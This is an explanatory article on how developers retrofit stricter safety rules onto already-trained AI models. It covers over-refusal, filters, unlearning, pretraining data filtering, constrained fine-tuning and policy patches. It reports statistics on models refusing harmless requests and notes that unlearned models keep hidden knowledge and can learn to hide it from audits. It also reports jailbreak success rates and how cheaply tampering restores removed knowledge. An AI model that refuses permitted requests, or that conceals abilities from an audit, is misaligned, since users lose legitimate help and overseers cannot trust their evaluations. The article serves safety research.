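# Retrofitting stricter safety requirements onto AI systems that are already trained

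## What changes when a safety requirement tightens after training?

A safety requirement for an AI system prohibits a behavior or limits how often it may occur. Developers train a system with one set of requirements in mind, but the requirements keep changing after release. When they become stricter, the developer has to bring the system up to a standard it wasn't trained to meet. Changes to the system for this purpose are called retrofits, and they range from further training to checks around the model to taking the product off the market.

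Tightening a safety requirement after training is difficult partly because of how these systems acquire their behaviour. A programmer can forbid something in an ordinary program by editing the relevant lines of code, but a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, has no such lines. It is a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch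 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or on rewards for good answers. Much of what a chatbot learns about refusing requests comes from fine-tuning.

When a safety requirement tightens after training, the model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. A developer cannot look up the weight that holds a particular rule and correct it. Retraining the model from scratch would let the developer build in the new requirement, but few can afford to do that each time a rule changes. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) notes that major releases improve safety but are infrequent and costly, and proposes a small add-on for models already in service.

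### The model and the system around it

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. The developer of such a system can give the model written instructions, which it receives before the user's message, and add filters, which are separate classifiers that block rule-breaking requests or responses. Permissions determine which tools and data the model can access. User accounts let the developer identify users and block those who misuse the service. The developer can change all of these without changing the model's weights.

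It can matter a good deal whether a requirement covers a model's direct output or what users see after filtering. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It requires at least 90% of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed risks, and it defines that output as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. On that wording, filtering out bad answers before users see them would not improve the score, so a provider whose model falls short would have to change the model.

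### Where stricter requirements come from

Stricter safety requirements can come from law, whether a broad statute such as the EU AI Act or a technical standard such as China's. A system already on the market when a legal requirement takes effect is called a legacy system, and the law may or may not cover it. Companies also set internal thresholds that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Incidents also lead to stricter requirements, when a deployed system does something its developer had not foreseen.

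One source of stricter requirements often triggers another. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that quickly became popular. Security concerns followed, and in March 2026 Chinese agencies issued urgent guidance on its use. Developers then had official rules to follow but very little good training data that reflected them.

### A lower limit and a new rule

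A requirement can tighten in two ways, and they leave the developer with different work to do.

The simpler case is a lower limit, meaning a cut in the highest rate or amount of harm that a requirement allows. The Chinese standard in effect limits risky output to 10%, and regulators would halve that limit if they raised the pass mark from 90% to 95%. The standard already calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, so a provider could compare its existing score with the new pass mark at once, then retest after a retrofit to see whether the score had improved.

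A new written rule (a requirement in ordinary language, such as a usage policy or a legal ban) may concern something nobody has measured. Wu and colleagues point out that such rules tend to appear before anyone has collected examples to train or test on. The developer then does not know how often the system breaks the rule, and has to decide what counts as breaking it.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the previous version of GPT-5 scored lowest on the subjects that the company's baseline safety tests had left out. Those tests had long covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. The old model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, 50% of those about emotional reliance and 27% of those about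 other mental health problems. After the update, the scores were 91%, 97% and 92%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, and the three tests may not be equally hard.

Before the training that led to those scores, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree about roughly one response in four, a limit of one violation in ten thousand has no clear meaning until someone settles the disputed cases.

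### Violation rate and over-refusal

Two measurements describe how well a system keeps to a rule. The violation rate is the share of forbidden requests or risky situations in which the system does what the requirement forbids. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define these as the conditional probabilities of an unsafe output given a toxic prompt and of a refusal given a benign one. The two rates have different denominators, which matters when harmless requests vastly outnumber forbidden ones.

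Wu and colleagues define a requirement that covers both safety and helpfulness. For a harmful request, the probability of a safe response must be at least 1 − ε. For a harmless request, the probability of a response that is both safe and helpful must be at least 1 − δ. A stricter rule lowers ε, the tolerated chance of a violation. Without a fixed δ, the tolerated chance of an unhelpful answer, a system that refuses everything passes. The Chinese standard guards against this with a second bank of questions that a model should answer. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, a model must refuse at least 95% of questions sampled from the forbidden bank and may refuse at most 5% of those sampled from the legitimate one.

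Blocking more forbidden requests tends to mean blocking more harmless ones too, because the two can look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A person can easily tell these apart, but a classifier has to score them on a scale and can rate the harmless one as more harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests a filter that gives each request a probability of being harmful and blocks those at 0.5 or above. The filter scored "What is suicide?" at 0.59 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" at 0.47, so it blocked the first and let the second through. If the operator lowers the cut-off enough to block the second question, the filter will still block the first.

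Their totals show the same trade-off. They ran 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones chosen to sound dangerous through a small language model, with and without the filter. The filter cut the share of harmful prompts that were answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 1.2% to 10.8%. The 73.2% figure somewhat overstates the harm because it counts every response that was not a refusal. In a hand check of 40 such responses from the unfiltered model, 34 were harmful. Stricter cut-offs lowered the first rate and raised the second, and looser ones did the reverse. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector that guards models able to read images as well as text. An operator can move that detector's cut-off without retraining anything, so this is about the easiest retrofit there is.

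Training a model to refuse has a similar side effect. Developers commonly fine-tune on harmful requests paired with refusals, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate refusal with all the wording that recurs in those requests, including harmless wording. It then also refuses harmless requests that share the wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Safety instructions can also make a model less willing to answer harmless questions. When Wu and colleagues put a safety policy before each request to a small Llama model, the average success rate of harmful requests and attacks fell from 19.3% to 8.2%, but the share of alarming-sounding but harmless questions that the model fully answered also fell, from 92.0% to 68.8%.

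The trade-off between violations and refusals varies across systems. Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and violation rates in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B had an over-refusal rate of 0.80% and a violation rate of 0.16%. Airavata, a model built for India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a developer with a finished model and a deadline is mostly limited to quick adjustments, such as a lower cut-off or a stricter instruction, and these usually reduce violations by increasing refusals. Improving both rates at once requires a model or filter that discriminates better, which generally means more training. Training has its own drawback, capability loss, which is a drop in the system's usefulness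 or skill, sometimes on tasks unrelated to the new rule.

### Where a developer can act

The developer can change the model's weights, the checks around it, or access to it, or can take it out of service. The checks include filters for chatbots and runtime shields for robots or software agents. A runtime shield examines each proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it exceeds the limit. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the options for a model found to be dangerous after release. A company can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap prompts per hour, filter outputs, remove tools, ban high-stakes uses, or shut the model down.

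Companies have shut down AI systems soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. But O'Brien and colleagues note that neither product had been available long enough for other businesses to build on it. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many applications depend on it, and in some industries sudden removal could itself cause deaths.

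Nearly all of these options depend on the developer still controlling the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one may keep using it.

### A chatbot with a new limit

A hypothetical chatbot shows how demanding a stricter limit can be. It receives 10 million requests a day, and a new written rule forbids 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. That share is somewhat high but not fanciful: OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. The chatbot complies with 1% of the forbidden requests. Its daily violations are therefore

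10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100.

The rule comes with a limit of one violation a day. If traffic stays the same, a retrofit must cut the violation rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. The filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested cut harmful answers about thirtyfold, starting from a model that answered most of what it should have refused. OpenAI estimated that its update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, or about three- to fivefold. These results come from different systems and rules, so they are only a rough guide to scale, but neither is close to a hundredfold.

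The developer can try to reduce each factor in the multiplication. Fine-tuning and filters target the last one, the violation rate. Closing the accounts of people who send forbidden requests targets the middle one, but on its own it would have to eliminate 99% of such requests. Withdrawing the system reduces the first factor to zero, which ends all violations but also all legitimate use.

The other 9,990,000 requests each day are harmless. Each percentage-point increase in over-refusal turns away 99,900 of them, about a thousand for each of the 99 violations prevented. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, points out that at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless traffic means more harmless requests blocked. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test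 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the developer wanted the retrofit to turn away no more harmless requests than the chatbot receives forbidden ones, over-refusal could rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

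## When does a stricter requirement call for full retraining?

Full retraining means training a replacement model from scratch, usually on changed data. Most stricter requirements don't call for it, because they concern what a system says or does, which a developer can change with fine-tuning or filters. The case for retraining is strongest when the requirement concerns what the model is able to do. A language model gets most of its knowledge and skills from pre-training, and later training mainly affects which of them it uses.

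### Rules about answers and rules about abilities

A rule about biological weapons could forbid a chatbot to give users instructions for making them, or it could require that the model lack the knowledge to help, even if someone tampers with it. Refusal training and filters address the first rule directly, and the violation rate measures how well they work. A chatbot that refused every such request could still fail the second rule, because it would still have the knowledge, and someone could get past the refusals with clever wording or by fine-tuning the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pre-trained model has it.

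Full retraining suits some rules better than others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) distinguishes knowledge from propensities, which are general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of the training documents, so a developer can hope to find those documents and leave them out. But a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, and earlier experiments that removed toxic text from the training data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. If this hypothesis holds, a new rule against abusive language is a poor reason to retrain from scratch, and a rule against expertise in dangerous pathogens is a better one.

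### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Before paying for a new run, a developer would want to know whether the knowledge can come out of the existing model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to do this. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject while staying good at everything else. In symbols, it minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

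where each term on the right is the model's prediction error on one set of texts. Another method, RMU, works on the model's internal activity. It pushes the activity that the unwanted subject produces towards a random direction and holds the rest in place. Both cost far less than pre-training.

Unlearned models often pass tests of their outputs, but most still hold traces of what they were supposed to forget. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 public models that had learned facts about invented authors and then gone through unlearning by one of eight methods. Because the authors were invented, the auditors could compare each model with one that had never seen the facts. When a model no longer answered a question with the correct name, they looked for that name in its intermediate layers. In 85% of the models, the names were more accessible than in the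 comparison model. On a scale from 0 (never learned) to 1 (as accessible as before unlearning), the median was 0.69. The median was 0 for one method but 1 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know.

Models with higher scores also recovered the facts faster when the auditors fine-tuned them. But the score would probably be a poor pass mark for a regulator, because training a model to lower it can teach the model to hide the knowledge from the audit. When Song and colleagues trained models this way, the score fell, but the models recovered more of the facts afterwards.

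*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model's outputs are weak evidence that a capability has been removed. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from what remained in its old weights.

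Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 methods and found that those with similar forgetting scores had quite different side effects. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the unlearning method RMU raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about ten-thousandfold on hazardous biology and cybersecurity material and about a hundredfold on related material that the model was meant to retain. Perplexity on general text didn't change, so a developer who tested only the hazardous material and general text would have missed the damage.

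Newer unlearning methods may do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports substantially more resistance to relearning when unlearning targets parts of the model's internal representations that earlier methods left largely unchanged. For now, unlearning can add a layer of protection to a model whose weights stay with the developer, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

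### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start through pretraining data filtering. The developer classifies the training documents, removes the ones that teach the unwanted subject, and trains a new model on the rest.

The first step of filtering has to use little computing per document, since a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a language model to draw up keywords from 24,453 papers on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the keywords and passed without further checks. A small classifier then separated worrying material from ordinary biology in the rest. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as the training.

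The second step needs a threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more dangerous material but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on test documents was too expensive to run on everything, and when the team added it as a second check, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained without filtering. The team suspects this happened because its test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real ones.

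The third step is the new training run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strongest filter used the keyword list alone and removed about 8% of pre-training documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. The researchers observed no loss on unrelated tests.

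The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, while the same text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This difference matters to any developer whose customers adapt its models.

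Anthropic's filter had a more modest effect, cutting accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, again with no significant loss elsewhere. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has written that the two positive studies are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

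In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger systems. But in these models, undoing document filtering through fine-tuning took only about 1.5 times as much training text as undoing RMU.

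In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained against the unwanted subject throughout pre-training, in addition to filtering. In a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the knowledge, 2.1 million tokens instead of 0.1 million. That is still small, about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training.

Researchers disagree about how well filtering protects against a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models and found that about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model. Both estimates assume that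 the attacker already has suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle, as *Deep Ignorance* points out, because the weapons-related datasets and tests it drew on cost over $200,000 to make. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise a more basic doubt. They report that the filtered models' advantage can vanish when the same model is rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form.

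Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A chatbot with web access could therefore look up a subject that was filtered out of its training data and break a rule against explaining it, so its developer would also need refusals and runtime filters. In some subjects, the unwanted knowledge is hard to isolate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, where the skills for attack and defence are closely intertwined.

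### Why developers wait for the next model

Filtering costs little compared with the training run that has to follow it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a run's cost by dividing its total calculations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight per token, which gives about 2.3 × 10²² for a *Deep Ignorance* model. The run would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $75,000 at the $4 an hour and 34% efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

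Training a frontier model costs thousands of times as much, at hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Chips and other hardware account for about half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff for most of the rest.

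A new run also takes a long time. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. That trend implies seven or eight months for a run at the end of 2026, though this is a rough estimate. Data preparation adds time before the run, and fine-tuning and safety testing add time after it.

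Because of these costs, developers usually leave changes to the training data for the next model. Adding a filter to a run that is already planned raises its cost by perhaps 1%, and probably less for a large model, since the cost of classifying documents depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. Repeating an old run to meet one new rule means paying for the whole run again. It also ties up chips that could be training a successor with better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each year, such improvements roughly triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. Under EU guidance, providers do not always have to retrain legacy models.

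The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows this in practice. Beam's developer removed personal data and sexual content before training, and postponed filters tailored to individual harms until future training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to a company document quoted by Fortune (2025). Outsiders can't tell how common such filtering is. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* authors, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training.

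Some methods need less computing than full retraining, but researchers have tested them only on fairly small models. Lee and colleagues put a model through unlearning, partly scrambled its weights, and then trained it to recover its remaining abilities by imitating the unlearned version. In tests on language and arithmetic, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. That saving is useful, but the method would still be very expensive at frontier scale.

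*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prepare for rules that don't exist yet. During pre-training, the method steers what the model learns about subjects such as virology or cybersecurity into separate modules, which the developer can later switch off. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as retraining on filtered data. The developer has to choose the subjects before pre-training, so the method can't help with a model that is already in service.

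Until a replacement is ready, the old model keeps its knowledge (open-weight copies keep it permanently), and safety depends on refusals, filters and control over who can use it. The hypothetical chatbot from the previous section broke its new rule 100 times a day. Over an eight-month wait, that is about 24,000 violations, compared with about 240 under the limit of one a day. A filter that cut violations thirtyfold would reduce the total to 800. For a rule about weapons, the count matters less because a single user who gets past the safeguards could do great harm.

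## How can a new rule be trained into a finished model?

Fine-tuning can change an existing model's behaviour within hours, whereas a replacement model may be months away. But it is hard to change only the behaviour the new rule covers, because a model uses many of the same weights to refuse a request as to write code or solve equations.

### Useful, close to the old model, and under the limit

Researchers often write this task as an optimisation problem with a constraint. A widely used version comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on rewards that reflect people's judgements. The method scores every answer twice. One network, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers to estimate how useful an answer is. Another, the cost model, learns in the same way to estimate how harmful it is. Fine-tuning then looks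 for a model π that will

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_old)

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, r is the usefulness score, c is the harm score, E is the average over many requests and answers, and τ is the limit. If every x is a forbidden request, and c is 1 for an answer that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the average of c is the violation rate. Real cost models give graded scores, so a developer must work out which average score corresponds to an acceptable violation rate.

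The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. For a single request it is

KL(π ‖ π_old) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows when the new model often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. The number β sets how heavily this distance counts. The term protects qualities that the reward model scores poorly, such as fluent language, and it discourages strange answers that happen to earn high scores.

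The limit applies to the average, not to each answer, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful reply. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately keeps the limit on the average, arguing that a constraint on the worst single answer would make training brittle.

### What a lower limit does

Training methods usually turn the constraint into a penalty. They maximise

E[r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_old),

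where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty weight. It works like a price: at λ = 2, one extra point of harm cancels two points of usefulness. The best λ is the smallest one that keeps average harm within the limit, because any higher value gives up usefulness for no reason.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the ideal model for a given λ:

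π(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β].

The new model is the old one with the probability of each answer scaled up for usefulness and down for harm, where λ is the weight on harm. Average harm provably never rises as λ grows, so a stricter limit on harm needs a λ at least as high as before. The KL distance between the old and new models tends to grow too. Every model that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the nearest acceptable model can't be any closer.

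The hypothetical chatbot from the first section complies with 1% of forbidden requests and has to get down to 0.01%. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1, a refusal has a cost of 0, and the two score equally for usefulness. The formula then divides the odds of a violation by e^(λ/β). Reaching 0.01% means dividing the odds by about 101, which requires a λ of about 4.6β. A limit of 0.001% requires a λ of about 6.9β. The distance on forbidden requests stays small in both cases (a KL of about 0.01), because the chatbot was already refusing nearly all of them.

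Errors in the cost model cause trouble because λ multiplies them. Suppose the cost model wrongly assigns a cost of 0.5 to answering a harmless question that the old chatbot answered 99% of the time. The penalty alone would raise refusals of that question from 1% to about 9% at the first limit and about 24% at the second. A reward for useful answers would offset some of this, but a stricter limit still increases the effect of every error in the cost model.

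Chittepu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. A λ of 0.6 just met their limit, while a λ of 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly less harmful. They applied the penalty without fine-tuning, by generating several answers and returning the one with the highest r − λc. In their comparison, a model fine-tuned with Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harm.

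The developer doesn't know the right λ in advance, so Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating λ. It raises λ when average harm is over the limit and lowers λ when average harm is under it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard approach, with λ kept at or above zero. The developer has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the memory and computing this takes as a serious drawback.

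*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that takes less computation when the limit keeps changing. The developer collects and scores the old model's answers, calculates the penalty λ from the stored scores, and then trains the model once. When the limit falls, the developer can reuse the scores, recalculate λ and run one new round of fine-tuning. The method assumes that some model can meet the limit with room to spare. If none can, no penalty will be high enough to enforce the limit.

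All of this presupposes a cost model that can recognise violations, which a developer may not have for a new written rule.

### PolicyAlign: training from the text of the rule

Wu and colleagues designed PolicyAlign for that situation. Its only supervision is the wording of the rule, and it works in three steps.

First, a strong model such as GPT-5.4 is given the rule and generates requests that would break it and that vary in subject, severity and phrasing. Nobody has to collect real cases or write example answers.

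Next, PolicyAlign selects the most useful requests. The model that needs the retrofit answers each one twice, once with the rule in its prompt and once without. Each request x then gets a score:

s(x) = ℓ(answer without the rule) − ℓ(answer with the rule),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer when it can't see the rule. A high score means that the model is confident in its usual answer and would rarely produce the rule-following one. A low score means that the rule makes little difference, so the request has little to teach. PolicyAlign keeps the requests with the highest scores.

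Training uses two versions of the same model, which Wu and colleagues call the student and the teacher. The student is given only the request and writes an answer. The teacher also has the rule in its prompt, and it calculates next-token probabilities at each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them. Since the student wrote the answer, the corrections apply to things it tends to write. After training, the student should respond without the rule in its prompt roughly as it would have with it.

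This took about 10 GPU hours for a model with 7 billion weights. At $4 per GPU hour, the rate used in the earlier estimate of $75,000 for training a model of that size from scratch, it would cost about $40, plus the cost of generating the requests.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, compared PolicyAlign with other methods on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The violation figures in the table average four tests, two with plainly harmful requests and two with jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). The harmless requests sound dangerous. The skills average covers general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science.

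| Method | Violation rate | Harmless requests fully answered | Skills average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Rule in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the rule | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

Plain fine-tuning trained the model to copy safe answers that another model had written. It removed most violations, but the model's mathematics score fell from 53.4% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was given the rule, preserved skills much better but made the model stop answering nearly as many harmless requests. PolicyAlign reduced violations the most and preserved more answers to harmless requests than any other method that changed the weights. Even so, the share of harmless requests that the model failed to answer doubled, from 5.6%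 to 11.2%.

PolicyAlign's small gain in skills is probably noise. The largest part came from a science test with 198 questions, where the model got about four more right. The safety result is more surprising, because the student ended up much safer than the same model with the rule in its prompt, which is how the teacher started out. This is possibly because the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so the teacher also improves during training.

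When Wu and colleagues used the scores to select requests, the violation rate on one jailbreak test was 12.4%, compared with 25.9% when they picked the same number at random. The model answered about the same share of harmless requests either way, so the requests selected by score seem to have taught it something more specific than general caution.

The average violation rate combines two different results. PolicyAlign reduced violations on the plainly harmful requests to zero, but the base model had complied with only 2.2% and 0.6% of those. On the jailbreak tests, the rates fell from 62.3% to 12.4% and from 61.0% to 15.4%, so about one attempt in seven still succeeded. These are roughly fivefold and fourfold reductions, but the hypothetical chatbot needs a hundredfold one.

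These results are also weak evidence about a truly new rule. The rule text came from the US government's guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the model already refused nearly all the direct requests, so much of the training reinforced behaviour it had already learned. Tests with professional codes of conduct are closer to the real problem. With a rule based on the ethics code of the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, average harmfulness on one set of financial requests fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is still some way from full compliance. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions, compared with 85.6% after plain fine-tuning. In medicine, PolicyAlign lowered accuracy on exam questions from 58.9% to 57.3%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 46.0%.

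The biggest limitation is model size. Wu and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than frontier systems. The 14-billion model did best, with violations down from 23.9% to 3.0% and almost no change in skills. The researchers also tested only single text exchanges, and they rewrote each rule as clear instructions beforehand. Real rules can be long, vague or inconsistent with one another, and a teacher model that misinterprets a rule will pass the error on.

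### Lighter changes: prefixes and adapters

A developer doesn't have to change all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common economical form of fine-tuning, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

B and A are thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. α is a scaling factor, and the rank, r, sets how many independent directions the correction can have. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192 numbers to train.

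A policy patch is an even smaller change. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep the model's weights unchanged and train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that is added before each request. These tokens don't have to correspond to real words, as an ordinary instruction does, so training can set them to any numerical values that produce the right behaviour. For Llama-2-7B, the patch has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. A company could send it as a file of less than half a megabyte to customers who run the model themselves, though they could choose not to use it.

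Training a patch requires a second model that already behaves more safely. The patch first learns to make the original model imitate the safer model's answers. It then learns from pairs of answers, one from each model, to prefer the safer model's. Arif and colleagues need only the safer model's text, not its weights, and that model can come from a different developer. But for a rule that is new to everyone, there may be no safer model to copy.

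On Llama-2-7B, the patch and a rank-1 LoRA correction each reduced toxicity by 69%. A rank-16 correction, with 200 times as many parameters as the patch, reduced it by 73%. Arif and colleagues report that the patch slowed the model by 2.5% and the rank-16 correction slowed it by 24%. This comparison makes the patch look better than it should, because a developer can permanently add a LoRA correction to the original weights, after which it takes no extra time to run.

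Patches for different rules combine badly. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias. On 120 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the toxic rate was 100% without a patch and 43% with the toxicity patch. The rate returned to 100% when they averaged the two patches, and was 83% when they trained the second patch to work behind the first. The best result came from training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in. This nearly eliminated the measured bias, but the toxic rate was still 58%. A developer who expects a series of new rules would therefore need to retrain and retest the patch each time instead of adding another one.

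Safety adapters are small networks that run beside the model and read its internal activity. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, developed a version at Apple in which the adapter produces its own scores for the next token. The system mixes these with the model's scores:

final scores = w · (model's scores) + (1 − w) · (adapter's scores).

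At w = 1 the original model answers alone, and a lower w gives the adapter more influence. The developer can change w while the system is running, so lowering it may be enough to meet a slightly stricter limit. But the useful range of w is limited. The best setting for one small adapter reduced a score for harmful answers by only 45%, and conversation quality fell quickly beyond that point.

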